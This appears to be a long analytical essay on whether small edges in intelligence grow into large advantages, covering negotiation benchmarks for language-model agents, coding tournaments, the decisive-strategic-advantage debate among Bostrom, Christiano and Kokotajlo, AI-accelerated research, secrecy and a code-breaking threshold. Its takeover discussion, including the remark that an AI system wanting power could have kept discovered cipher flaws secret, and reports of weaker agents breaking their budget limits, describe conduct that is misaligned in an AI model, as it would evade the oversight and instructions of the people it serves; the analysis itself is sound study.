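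Ability helps people who invest in shares. In *IQ, Trading Behavior, and Performance*, Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa (2012) combined the Finnish army's intelligence test scores with records of men's share trading. Men with higher scores chose better shares, timed the market better and got better prices when they traded. They were also less prone to the common mistake of selling shares that had risen and keeping those that had fallen, and they made more use of losses to reduce their tax.

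Some of these gains come from making fewer mistakes rather than predicting better, so they are less vulnerable to imitation than gains from a secret forecast. But an investor can't keep reducing mistakes forever. Better investing may partly explain why capital income rose faster with ability than wages did in Bastani and colleagues' Swedish data, although inheritance and business ownership could also contribute.

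Differences in investment returns take a long time to produce large differences in wealth. If two people start with the same savings and one earns 7 per cent a year while the other earns 5 per cent, the first will have twice as much as the second after about 37 years.

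## AI agents bargaining and competing with one another

The evidence on soldiers, politicians and forecasters compares different people in different circumstances. With AI agents, researchers can rerun the same negotiation and change only the model on one side, so any difference in the result comes from the model or from chance. But they rank models by size, price tier or generation, none of which measures how much better one model thinks than another. The experiments therefore show fairly well whether a better model gains, but not whether the gains grow or shrink as the gap in ability widens.

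In bargaining, the size of the joint gain is easy to confuse with how it is split. If a seller will take no less than €80 for a bicycle and a buyer will pay no more than €100, a sale at any price in between creates a joint gain of €20. The price only determines each side's share, so at €95 the seller gains €15 and the buyer €5. When a deal also covers quantity, delivery or a warranty, good negotiators can increase the joint gain.

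### Haggling over a price

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Each model bought from and sold to every model, including a copy of itself. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew the budget. The main measure was the buyer's discount as a percentage of the retail price.

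The average discount that GPT-3.5, the weakest model, got as a buyer varied by up to 14.9 percentage points depending on which model was selling, while the discount it gave as a seller varied by only 2.6 points depending on the buyer.

A separate comparison pitted weaker models against DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators, on 39 cases that every pairing had completed.

| Model facing DeepSeek-R1 | Discount it obtained as buyer | Discount it gave as seller |
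|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 3.0% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 3.1% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 5.1% | 11.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a copy) | 6.1% | 6.1% |

Weak sellers lost much more than weak buyers, probably partly because the retail price limited how much buyers could lose. A buyer who got no discount would have done only 6.1 points worse than DeepSeek-R1, while a weak seller could end up selling near the wholesale cost.

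Zhu and colleagues also tested six Qwen models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Larger models got better prices in both roles. In the table, doubling the size from 7 to 14 billion parameters improves the price by about 2 percentage points in each role. If every doubling did the same, there would be diminishing returns to size, because each further 2 points would take twice as many extra parameters as the last.

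Profits differed far more than prices. Most models made about 9.6 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5, and GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times as much. If a product costs the seller €80 and sells for €96 instead of €82, the buyer pays only 17 per cent more, but the seller's profit rises from €2 to €16. A modest edge in haggling can therefore multiply a seller's profit when margins are thin.

The experiment had no human customers who could notice a bad price. The agents had instructions to reject any deal that broke their limits, but the weaker ones often failed to. The smaller Qwen model in the table went over its budget in about 12 per cent of cases. It was also especially likely to keep haggling until the 30-round limit after the seller had named a final price.

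### The joint gain and each side's share

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied negotiations between a supplier and a buyer in which only the buyer knows how strong demand for the product is. The two have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and get nothing if they fail. When each of nine models negotiated with a copy of itself, flagship models achieved 98.9 per cent of the possible joint gain, mid-tier models 96.4 per cent and older baseline models 91.0 per cent.

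Moving from baseline to mid-tier adds 5.4 points and moving from mid-tier to flagship adds another 2.5, so the gains level off, as they must near 100 per cent. But waste falls from 9.0 to 3.6 to 1.1 per cent, so each step removes 60 to 70 per cent of what remained.

The flagships' advantage also depends on delay carrying little penalty. They took 3.25 rounds on average, compared with 2.75 for the baseline models. When Liang and Xu reduced the payoffs for every round of delay, flagships achieved 65.3 per cent, mid-tier models 68.0 per cent and baseline models 65.4 per cent. Better models were still much safer to use. One side agreed to a deal that would lose it money in 19.2 per cent of the baseline models' negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for mid-tier models and none for flagships.

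*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents against the same simulated opponent, whose limits only the researchers knew. The leading models closed almost all the possible deals, so that measure had levelled off, but they still differed in how much of the gain they won.

Liang and Xu conclude that capability determines the size of the joint gain, while patience determines how the two sides divide it. Patience is a number in each agent's instructions that sets how fast its payoff shrinks with delay. It accounted for 90 per cent of the explained variation in shares, and capability for 8 per cent. But the factors they studied explained only 15 per cent of all the variation in shares, and both sides used the same model, so neither had an edge in capability.

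The negotiations between GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini are a better test of how much a cognitive edge helps. The table shows the buyer's share of the joint gain.

| | GPT-5.2 buys | GPT-5-mini buys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 sells | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini sells | 52.3% | 41.9% |

GPT-5.2 took about 59 per cent of the joint gain against GPT-5-mini, averaged over both roles. Switching from the smaller model to the larger one added 8.6 points on average against either opponent. These two averages have to be equal because each side gets whatever share the other doesn't, so they aren't evidence of a linear return. Testing for a curve would require at least three models, with their ability measured on a meaningful scale.

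Bargaining position mattered more than the choice of model. In these GPT negotiations, the buyer's share was about 26 per cent when delay hurt the buyer much more and about 67 per cent when delay hurt the seller much more. A weaker agent with plenty of time could therefore do better than a stronger one in a hurry, as extra pieces can make up for a lower chess rating.

Skill at increasing the joint gain doesn't guarantee a good share of it either. Bargaining with a copy of itself, Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, achieved 98.7 per cent of the possible joint gain, slightly more than GPT-5.2 did. Yet when it sold to the OpenAI and Google flagships, it kept only 27 per cent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which did best in these contests, typically opened by claiming 82 to 92 per cent of the gain.

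*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared models with students who had just taken a negotiation course at a leading American business school. In a job-offer exercise, pairs of students achieved 87 per cent of the possible joint gain, pairs of GPT-5 agents 96 per cent and pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents 80 per cent. Adding software to track what the other side wanted and plan each round raised Claude Opus 4.5 to 90 per cent but GPT-5 only to 97. GPT-5 also did at least as well as the students when it bargained against them.

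### Leverage that agents don't use

Some studies have found that models bargain badly even when they have an advantage. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used a house sale in which the seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People typically settled at $230,000. Two of the four models tested typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the whole gain. The researchers then varied the time pressure on each side and how good its alternatives were. GPT-4o-mini still typically settled at $225,000, whether the seller's position was strong or weak.

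Shah and colleagues also report that better models don't negotiate better, but their evidence is weak. They tested four small OpenAI models, and each bargained only with a copy of itself. If a better model improves both sides equally, the price may not change.

The newer models in Liang and Xu's study did respond to leverage, but less than theory predicts. The buyer's share should have risen from about 13 per cent when the seller was much more patient to about 91 per cent when the buyer was. It rose from 40 to 71 per cent, about two fifths of the predicted change.

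Knowing what the other side wants may not help either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a Qwen model negotiate a car sale with ten terms, including price, colour and warranty. In some trials, one agent received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The researchers scored each side's result from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (its ideal deal).

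Giving the seller the buyer's priorities raised the buyer's average score from 0.65 to 0.72 and lowered the seller's from 0.45 to 0.40. The seller's loss could be due to chance, but the information clearly gave it no large advantage. The agents' written reasoning shows that they understood these priorities, but sellers tended to offer buyers what they wanted without asking for much in return. Requiring agents to name something they wanted in exchange for each concession didn't make the deals more efficient.

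The final price depended much more on the first price either side proposed than on how much each side cared about price. If that is common, a weaker agent might partly offset its disadvantage by making a bold first offer. It also means that a model that became much better at reading its opponents could gain very little in negotiations unless it became better at acting on what it learned.

### Noticing a bad deal and walking away

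Unlike most of these experiments, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had real customers. In it, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude models trade their belongings for them. Each employee told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents bargained for a week without asking anyone's approval. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and employees carried out its deals.

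For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The average price was about $20, so the better model was worth 12 or 13 per cent in each role. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. In the real market, people made an average of 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases. At that rate, having Opus was worth about $14, plus the value of the roughly two extra deals its users made. The experiment compared only two models, so it can't show whether a larger gap between models would bring a proportionally larger advantage.

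People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for deals made by Opus. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. After seeing the results of all four markets, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results. That split could easily be due to chance, but 28 people are too few to rule out a real preference for Opus.

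Noticing wouldn't have helped them during the experiment, because they couldn't step in. In an ordinary market, the owner of the bike could look up similar ones and refuse $38, or switch to a better agent. Telling the agent to be more aggressive might not help, since Anthropic found that such instructions had no clear effect on prices or sales. Better supporting software can help a weaker model catch up. In *PieArena*'s contests over deals with several terms, it moved ERNIE 4.5 from 12th to seventh of 13.

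A buyer with a weak agent can also go to another seller, if the agent can make use of the choice. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in markets of different sizes, including some where one buyer chose among competing sellers. Its score mainly rewards deals with a large joint gain. The best model scored only 42.3 out of 100, and average scores were 5.7 points lower in larger markets than in two-party bargaining.

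These bargaining gains fall far short of power. A buyer who overpays by $2.45 for a second-hand lamp loses only that money, and the seller gains no say over anything else the buyer does. Bargaining needs the consent of both sides, so even a perfect negotiator can't push the other side past the point where it would rather walk away, as long as the other side's agent respects that limit. In Liang and Xu's study, both sides got nothing if they walked away, and GPT-5-mini still kept about 41 per cent against GPT-5.2, because the stronger agent needed a deal too. A better negotiator would come closer to having power if it could wait and controlled something the other side couldn't do without.

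### Whether early wins carry over

A single sale can't show whether one win makes the next more likely. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) had eight models write programs that competed in six games, including poker and simulated tank battles. The models kept their programs throughout each 15-round tournament, and before every round they could study records of the earlier ones and revise their code.

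Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished 29 Elo points ahead of GPT-5 and 437 ahead of the lowest-ranked model, Qwen3 Coder. By the Elo formula, it should beat GPT-5 in about 54 per cent of tournaments and Qwen3 Coder in about 93 per cent. The formula assumes an S-shaped relation between skill and winning, so these ratings can't be used to test that assumption. The best model also varied between games, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came only fourth in poker.

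Losses tended to come in runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71 per cent of all rounds, but less than a third of rounds after a loss and less than 15 per cent after five losses in a row. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that models are bad at changing a failed strategy.

Differences between opponents could produce much the same pattern. Suppose a model wins every round in 59 per cent of its tournaments and 30 per cent of rounds in the rest, where its opponents are stronger. It would win 71 per cent of rounds overall but only 30 per cent of those after a loss, even though no round affects the next. The winner of a round also gained no extra time or resources, so early wins had little chance to compound. Some early leads faded, as GPT-5 tended to do worse in later rounds and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to do better.

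The losing models often failed to identify why they had lost. In almost 80 per cent of rounds, OpenAI's o3 made changes that neither the records nor its own tests supported. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in more than half of rounds. Letting three of the models read their opponents' programs didn't help the weaker ones catch up. GPT-5, already the strongest of the three at the game, raised its win rate by 7.8 percentage points, although it looked at its opponent's program in only 13 per cent of rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked in almost every round and did slightly worse than before.

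Newer models may recover from losses better. In CodeClash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won no rounds against one human expert's program, although the models beat many other human-written programs. A human also narrowly beat an OpenAI model in one division of a leading programming contest in 2025, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). An OpenAI system beat all the human finalists at the 2026 event, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*.

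In a game called Core War, leads were less secure with more competitors. The winner changed from one round to the next 18 per cent of the time with two players and 48 per cent with six. Some of that increase comes simply from having more players, because if all were equally good, the winner would change 50 per cent of the time with two players and 83 per cent with six. Winners took 78 per cent of the points against one opponent but only 29 per cent against five, which is still well above an equal share of 17 per cent.

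## How a small lead could grow into a decisive one

In CodeClash, the winner of a round started the next one with the same time and resources as the loser, but AI companies keep what they win. A company with a better model can sell more of it, hire more researchers with the income, and use the model to help build its successor. A small lead could therefore become a large one, even if a slightly better model gives only a slight advantage at any given moment.

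In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), her notes for a reading group on the book, defines it as a set of advantages, technological or otherwise, sufficient for "complete world domination". The advantage is relative to everyone else. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it.

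A very capable AI needn't give anyone this advantage. As Grace notes, if its maker sells versions to many organisations, AI could do most of the world's work while no single group controls it. The advantage depends on the gap between one project and the rest. Bostrom thought that rapid progress would widen this gap and that the spread of ideas would narrow it. In his historical examples, the leading project was between a few months and a few years ahead of the next.

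In the same notes, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued against this view. He said that new technologies usually spread, because their owners make more money by selling them than by hoarding them, and that a small group does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. A commenter replied that the team would only have to beat, say, the world's armies rather than its whole economy, and could steal what it didn't produce. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that other people were more likely to seize a rich firm's assets than the firm was to get away with taking theirs.

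### Kokotajlo's argument and the flaw in it

Christiano expected AI to change the world much as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times as fast. People often call this a soft takeoff, and many concluded from it that no project could get far ahead. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's forecast but argued that there was still at least a 30 per cent chance that one project or AI would be able to take over the world.

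Kokotajlo inferred from military history that since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of all the others could have conquered them. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and fighter planes could easily defeat those of 30 years earlier. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times as fast, the lead needed for the same advantage shrinks to between three years and about four months. Leads of that length are fairly common among technology projects.

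The historical claim is plausible but imprecise. Kokotajlo says he is not a historian, and beating an older fleet is easier than governing the countries that own it. No country ever got 30 years ahead, because several great powers advanced together and kept one another in check. He attributes this to the difficulty of keeping secrets across a whole economy. England tried to keep its early industrial technology in the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints. A single company has far less to guard and needs to guard it for only a few years.

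In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading company starts a year ahead, and its lead may shrink to six months midway through the takeoff. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, six months equals 5 to 50 years of progress at the earlier pace. He wrote 15 to 150, apparently by mistake. For a six-month lead to reach his own 30-year threshold, progress would have to be about 60 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution.

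Kokotajlo later found a more serious problem. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If everyone starts innovating ten times as fast, a follower can produce the leader's extra ideas in a tenth of the time, so a three-year lead shrinks to less than four months even if the follower does no spying.

Suppose the leader has 1,200 ideas and the follower 1,000, and each project's stock doubles every year through its own work. After three years, the leader has 9,600 and the follower 8,000. The gap has grown from 200 ideas to 1,600, but the follower is still about three months behind. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

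Suppose instead that most new ideas come from public research. Over the same three years, both projects gain 7,000 public ideas, and the leader adds 100 of its own. The leader then has 8,300 ideas and the follower has 8,000. The leader has more private ideas than before, but at the follower's current pace its lead is only 19 days. Kokotajlo compares this to a strong wind pushing both cars.

Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, but he kept a narrower version. If one corporation was doing about 30 per cent of the important research when a takeoff of several years began, he thought that would probably be enough for a decisive advantage, because the corporation would be producing much of the acceleration itself. He also thought a company wouldn't have to defeat a government in a war if it could take control of it by lobbying and similar means.

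### What a lag of a few months is worth

If capability doubles at a steady rate, and the follower repeats the leader's progress after a fixed delay, then

capability ratio = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time).

| Time for capability to double | One-month lag | Three-month lag | Six-month lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 | 1.19 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 7 months | 1.10 | 1.35 | 1.81 | 3.3 |
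| 3.5 months | 1.22 | 1.81 | 3.3 | 10.8 |
| 1 month | 2 | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

A leader three months ahead of its rival is 19 per cent more capable if capability doubles every year, and eight times as capable if it doubles every month. Under Tullock's contest formula with a decisiveness of 1, the leader would win 54 per cent of contests in the first case and 89 per cent in the second. The contest formula is the same in both cases, so the argument that a short lead could become decisive depends more on the speed of progress than on convex returns at any one moment. Christiano's 10,000-fold advantage amounts to about 13 doublings, which is a lead of just over 13 years if capability doubles yearly and just over 13 months if it doubles monthly.

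The middle rows of the table use measured rates. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task can take people before AI models usually fail at it. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR first estimated that this length doubled every seven months, but for models released since 2024 it doubled about every 3.5 months.

Task length is only one possible scale, though, and these tasks may be easier for AI than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal work. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the benchmark-based lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. An overestimate by a constant factor wouldn't change the doubling time. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October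 2026 than the forecasts implied, which would make a lag of a few months a smaller disadvantage.

The formula also assumes that the lag stays the same when progress speeds up, and Kokotajlo's correction shows that it may not. If capability doubles yearly and the follower is three months behind, the leader is 1.19 times as capable. If the doubling time then falls to one month and the follower still trails by three months, that ratio rises to 8. But if shared research has sped up both projects equally, the ratio stays at 1.19 and the lag falls to about a week.

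Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of its training, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A rival three months behind OpenAI would have trailed by 0.0055 at the old pace and would trail by 0.039 at the new one. But a rival trailing by 0.022 would have needed a year to reach OpenAI's current loss at the old pace, and would need about seven weeks at the new one.

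It isn't clear how long the new pace will last. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem in early 2026, and then benefited all at once from two years of ordinary human research. If so, the pace may slow once that backlog is used up. As Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, loss also doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems. Two broader indices of capability show no such break in the trend, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes the discrepancy to differences in how much models gain from writing longer outputs.

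### When AI does the research

A leader can also widen the gap by moving faster than its rivals, and its own models may help it do so. METR spent 11 weeks examining this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively estimated that AI assistance explained about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

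If capability doubled every year at the old pace, a company moving twice as fast would double its advantage each year over a rival that kept to that pace. But METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Including other companies' models brought the estimate down to 1.4, and at that pace the advantage would grow by 32 per cent a year.

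Researchers have to work very much faster to double the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the reasoning. Models improve because companies use more computing power for training and because they find better methods. If each accounts for half of the progress, and computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Finding new methods in turn takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, then

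pace of new methods = √(researchers' speed × computing power for experiments),

with everything measured relative to its old level. To find new methods two to three times as fast without more experiments, researchers must therefore work four to nine times as fast. Since the easiest ideas go first, Cotra raises this to about ten times, close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report informally.

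These returns diminish steeply, and tighter bottlenecks would make them diminish faster. In Jones's model of research, if half the budget goes to researchers' work and *b* is one half, methods can never improve more than four times as fast, however fast the researchers become. Tripling the pace of improvement would require researchers to work 42 times as fast.

Jones's model also shows how a small lead could suddenly become valuable. If machines do their share of the research almost instantly, only the tasks left to people take time. Reducing the human share from 50 to 45 per cent then makes progress 1.23 times as fast, but reducing it from 10 to 5 per cent makes it four times as fast. A company that automates the last few tasks slightly before its rivals could quickly extend its lead. Cotra thinks the acceleration may be self-reinforcing, and notes that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence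 within a year.

The remaining tasks may be the hardest to automate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports results from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which measured the performance of the company's own agents. The agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 79 per cent of jobs that involved checking on training runs, but they failed at 75 per cent of the complex coding tasks involved in running finished models. Judgement is another weakness. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

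OpenAI's figures also show that Anthropic isn't the only company using AI for research. If every leading company speeds up by the same factor, no company's lead, measured in time, grows. The gap in capability can still grow, as it does between the two cars, but only if each company relies mostly on its own discoveries.

A company that speeds up its progress may still lose the lead. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist examines individual companies' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once. OpenAI's progress became about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering, and it took the lead. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025, and Anthropic then took the lead. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic sped up later simply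 because it adopted large-scale training for reasoning later. If so, METR gives AI assistance too much credit.

METR had access to internal evidence that nostalgebraist lacks, so METR's explanation may well be right. But under either explanation, OpenAI's period of faster growth didn't keep it ahead for even two years.

### Secrecy, selling and theft

A company that wants to stay ahead has good reason to hide how it does so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had similar concerns about publishing the company's loss figures, remarking that doing so "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity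 As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

Outsiders may underestimate a lead if the leader's best model is unreleased. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic's own loss figures, published in December, included three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model was considerably more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. A rival that compared itself only with Fable 5.2 would think it was closer than it was, though the rival might also have an unreleased model.

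According to the same article, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people tend to overestimate the computing power needed to train the company's models. That makes secrecy more important, because if much of Anthropic's lead comes from its methods, a competitor that learned them wouldn't need an enormous training budget to catch up.

How quickly secrets leak could determine whether faster progress widens the gap. Suppose every secret takes six months to reach a company's rivals, whether through spies, departing employees or published papers. If the company makes ten discoveries a month, it has about 60 that nobody else knows. If AI helps it make 100 a month, it has about 600. The lag stays fixed while the gap in capability grows, as Kokotajlo first assumed. He argued that leaks wouldn't become 10 to 100 times as frequent, because people and institutions would still be working at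 human speed. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did.

Even after his correction, Kokotajlo thought this made a decisive advantage more likely with AI than with earlier technologies. He was less sure that it would outweigh the effect of shared progress. AI may also make spies faster, since it can search stolen documents and help a rival reproduce what they describe.

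A competitor that steals a finished model, rather than learning how to make one, closes the whole gap at once if it has the computers to run it, however fast progress has been. Bostrom thought that even a project that could watch the leader closely might need months to change its own approach. A member of Grace's reading group asked why a government with access to the leader's code couldn't simply run it. Another replied that the thief might lack the right hardware or take some time to accept that its own approach was losing. The thief gets only the current model, so the leader could open a new gap if it prevented further thefts.

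Selling access to a model can help or hurt a project's lead. The income can pay for more computing power and staff, so one success helps to finance the next. Kokotajlo adds that a project known to be in the lead attracts investors and talented staff more easily, and that more users may provide more data. But some customers are competitors, who can study what they buy. A project that keeps its model to itself avoids this but gives up the income, and a less secretive rival may overtake it. Grace suspects that one choice will usually be clearly better. Her example is a lone inventor of writing, who should probably have shared it instead of trying to seize power with it, even though writing must have looked like a promising way to speed up further progress.

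Companies could also agree to pause. According to Kaplan, Pachocki proposed a series of shared limits, defined partly by loss. Each company would stay below the next limit until it got better at understanding and monitoring its models. A leader that waited three months at such a limit would lose a three-month lead if its rivals kept advancing until they reached the same limit.

### Discoveries that pay off all at once

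Rivals can also make the same discovery independently. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each company, while trying out models it had not yet released, had independently discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. Because the flaws lie in the mathematics behind those methods, anyone with a good enough model can look for them. The companies acknowledge this in the statement, writing that "American labs are not the only research labs".

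This is good evidence that a leading AI company can't count on being the only one to make a major discovery. It is weaker evidence about how long such a company would be alone, because the two companies haven't published the exact dates and might have found the weaknesses days or months apart. They have also said nothing about their methods, but other researchers can tell from the announcement alone that there is something to find.

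The returns to code-breaking, for example, have a threshold. Suppose that the best known attack on a cipher takes 2^80 steps and that an attacker can run only 2^70. The attacker then finds a series of improvements, each of which halves the number of steps. The first nine don't help, because the attack still takes too many steps. The tenth lets the attacker read every message that the cipher protects. An eleventh makes the attack faster but reveals no more messages.

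If one company has found ten of these improvements and its rival nine, the first can read everything and the second nothing. Only the tenth improvement changes what a company can read. The two companies would differ only slightly in ability, and nobody could predict the value of the tenth improvement from the gains that earlier ones brought. In the contests discussed earlier, the chance of winning rises gradually with ability, because luck sometimes makes the slightly stronger side lose. Here the result depends entirely on whether each company has found the tenth improvement.

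A small edge in reaching a threshold is valuable only until the rival reaches it too. If the rival finds its tenth improvement three months later, the first company's monopoly lasts three months. Defenders can shorten that monopoly by changing the cipher. Anthropic and OpenAI say that their discoveries don't affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics, and they plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. But many organisations will take longer to switch, and switching can't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded.

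It is unknown how much power these discoveries could have given either company. Neither has said which algorithms are affected. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency called the flaws "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, while the agency and two other federal bodies said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The companies also gave up much of whatever advantage they had by reporting the weaknesses to the American government, whereas a company or an AI system that wanted power could have kept them secret.

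Even a monopoly on an extremely powerful technology isn't necessarily decisive. In the discussion of Grace's notes, one commenter suggests that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities soon after it built the first atomic bombs. Another replies that the Soviet Union had already survived losing a great deal of territory, most of its factories and much of its army to the Germans, and would probably have responded to the destruction of a few cities by overrunning the rest of Europe. The American monopoly lasted four years, far longer than the gaps between today's leading AI companies. The United States didn't use those years to stop anyone else from building a bomb, which it would have had to do to turn a temporary monopoly into lasting control.

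## Trust, authority and numbers as sources of power

To keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb, the United States would have needed air crews willing to attack, inspectors willing to work in hostile countries and allies willing to lend airfields. Cleverer physicists couldn't have replaced any of them. If power usually depends on other people's cooperation, thinking better than everyone else may bring much less power than people assume when they argue about AI takeover.

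In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) observes that the most powerful people aren't the best abstract reasoners. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate and so go along with the president's decisions. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people about power, because they reward strategic reasoning and leave out most of what brings power elsewhere. He accepts that an AI could seek power and have a politician's skills. But he argues that AI companies mostly make their systems smarter by training them on valuable tasks such as coding, which needn't make the systems any better at getting people to follow them.

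In Swedish army records, test scores predicted who became a chief executive better than height did. This suggests that, at least for chief executives, Patel's other guess is wrong, namely that extreme power may be less closely related to abstract reasoning than to height. A reader of the essay reasonably objects by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president, and the moderate scores of Swedish leaders don't contradict that objection.

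Authority can also change hands suddenly. Suppose two rivals both claim to be president, and each army officer wants to obey whichever one the other officers will obey, because ending up on the losing side is dangerous. If everyone comes to expect that 55 officers in 100 will back the first claimant, the other 45 have a reason to switch, and a narrow lead becomes complete control of the army. Adler's popular singers benefit from a similar process. The small advantage that brings so much power here lies in what people expect of one another, and the cleverer claimant may not have it.

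### National and individual test scores

Patel takes his main evidence from the economist Garett Jones, who argues that intelligence matters far more for groups than for individuals. According to Jones's *National IQ and National Productivity* (2011), an extra 15 IQ points (1 SD) goes with about 15 per cent higher wages within a country, and perhaps less. Between countries, an extra 15 points in the average score goes with about 150 per cent higher productivity, making it 2.5 times as high.

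Migrants' wages show how weakly a person's own IQ is related to income. In *IQ in the Production Function*, Jones and Schneider (2010) found that each extra point in the average score of an immigrant's home country was associated with only 1 per cent higher wages in the United States. They estimated that the effect of ability on people's own productivity explains about a sixth of global inequality in log income. Jones suggests in an interview with Instituto Strom, *Hive Mind* (2018), that much of the relation between national scores and income comes from a "social multiplier", because people become more productive when those around them are clever.

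Jones proposes that higher-scoring countries save more, cooperate better, choose policies that favour markets and can make products that a single mistake would ruin. The evidence for the policy claim is thin, since it comes mainly from American surveys in which people with larger vocabularies held more pro-market views.

In theory, saving could turn a small advantage into a total one. In a standard growth model where countries can invest in one another, the most patient country eventually owns all the world's capital. Nothing close to that has happened. In 2007, the correlation between a country's average IQ and its holdings of American government bonds relative to the size of its economy was 0.39, so IQ accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in holdings.

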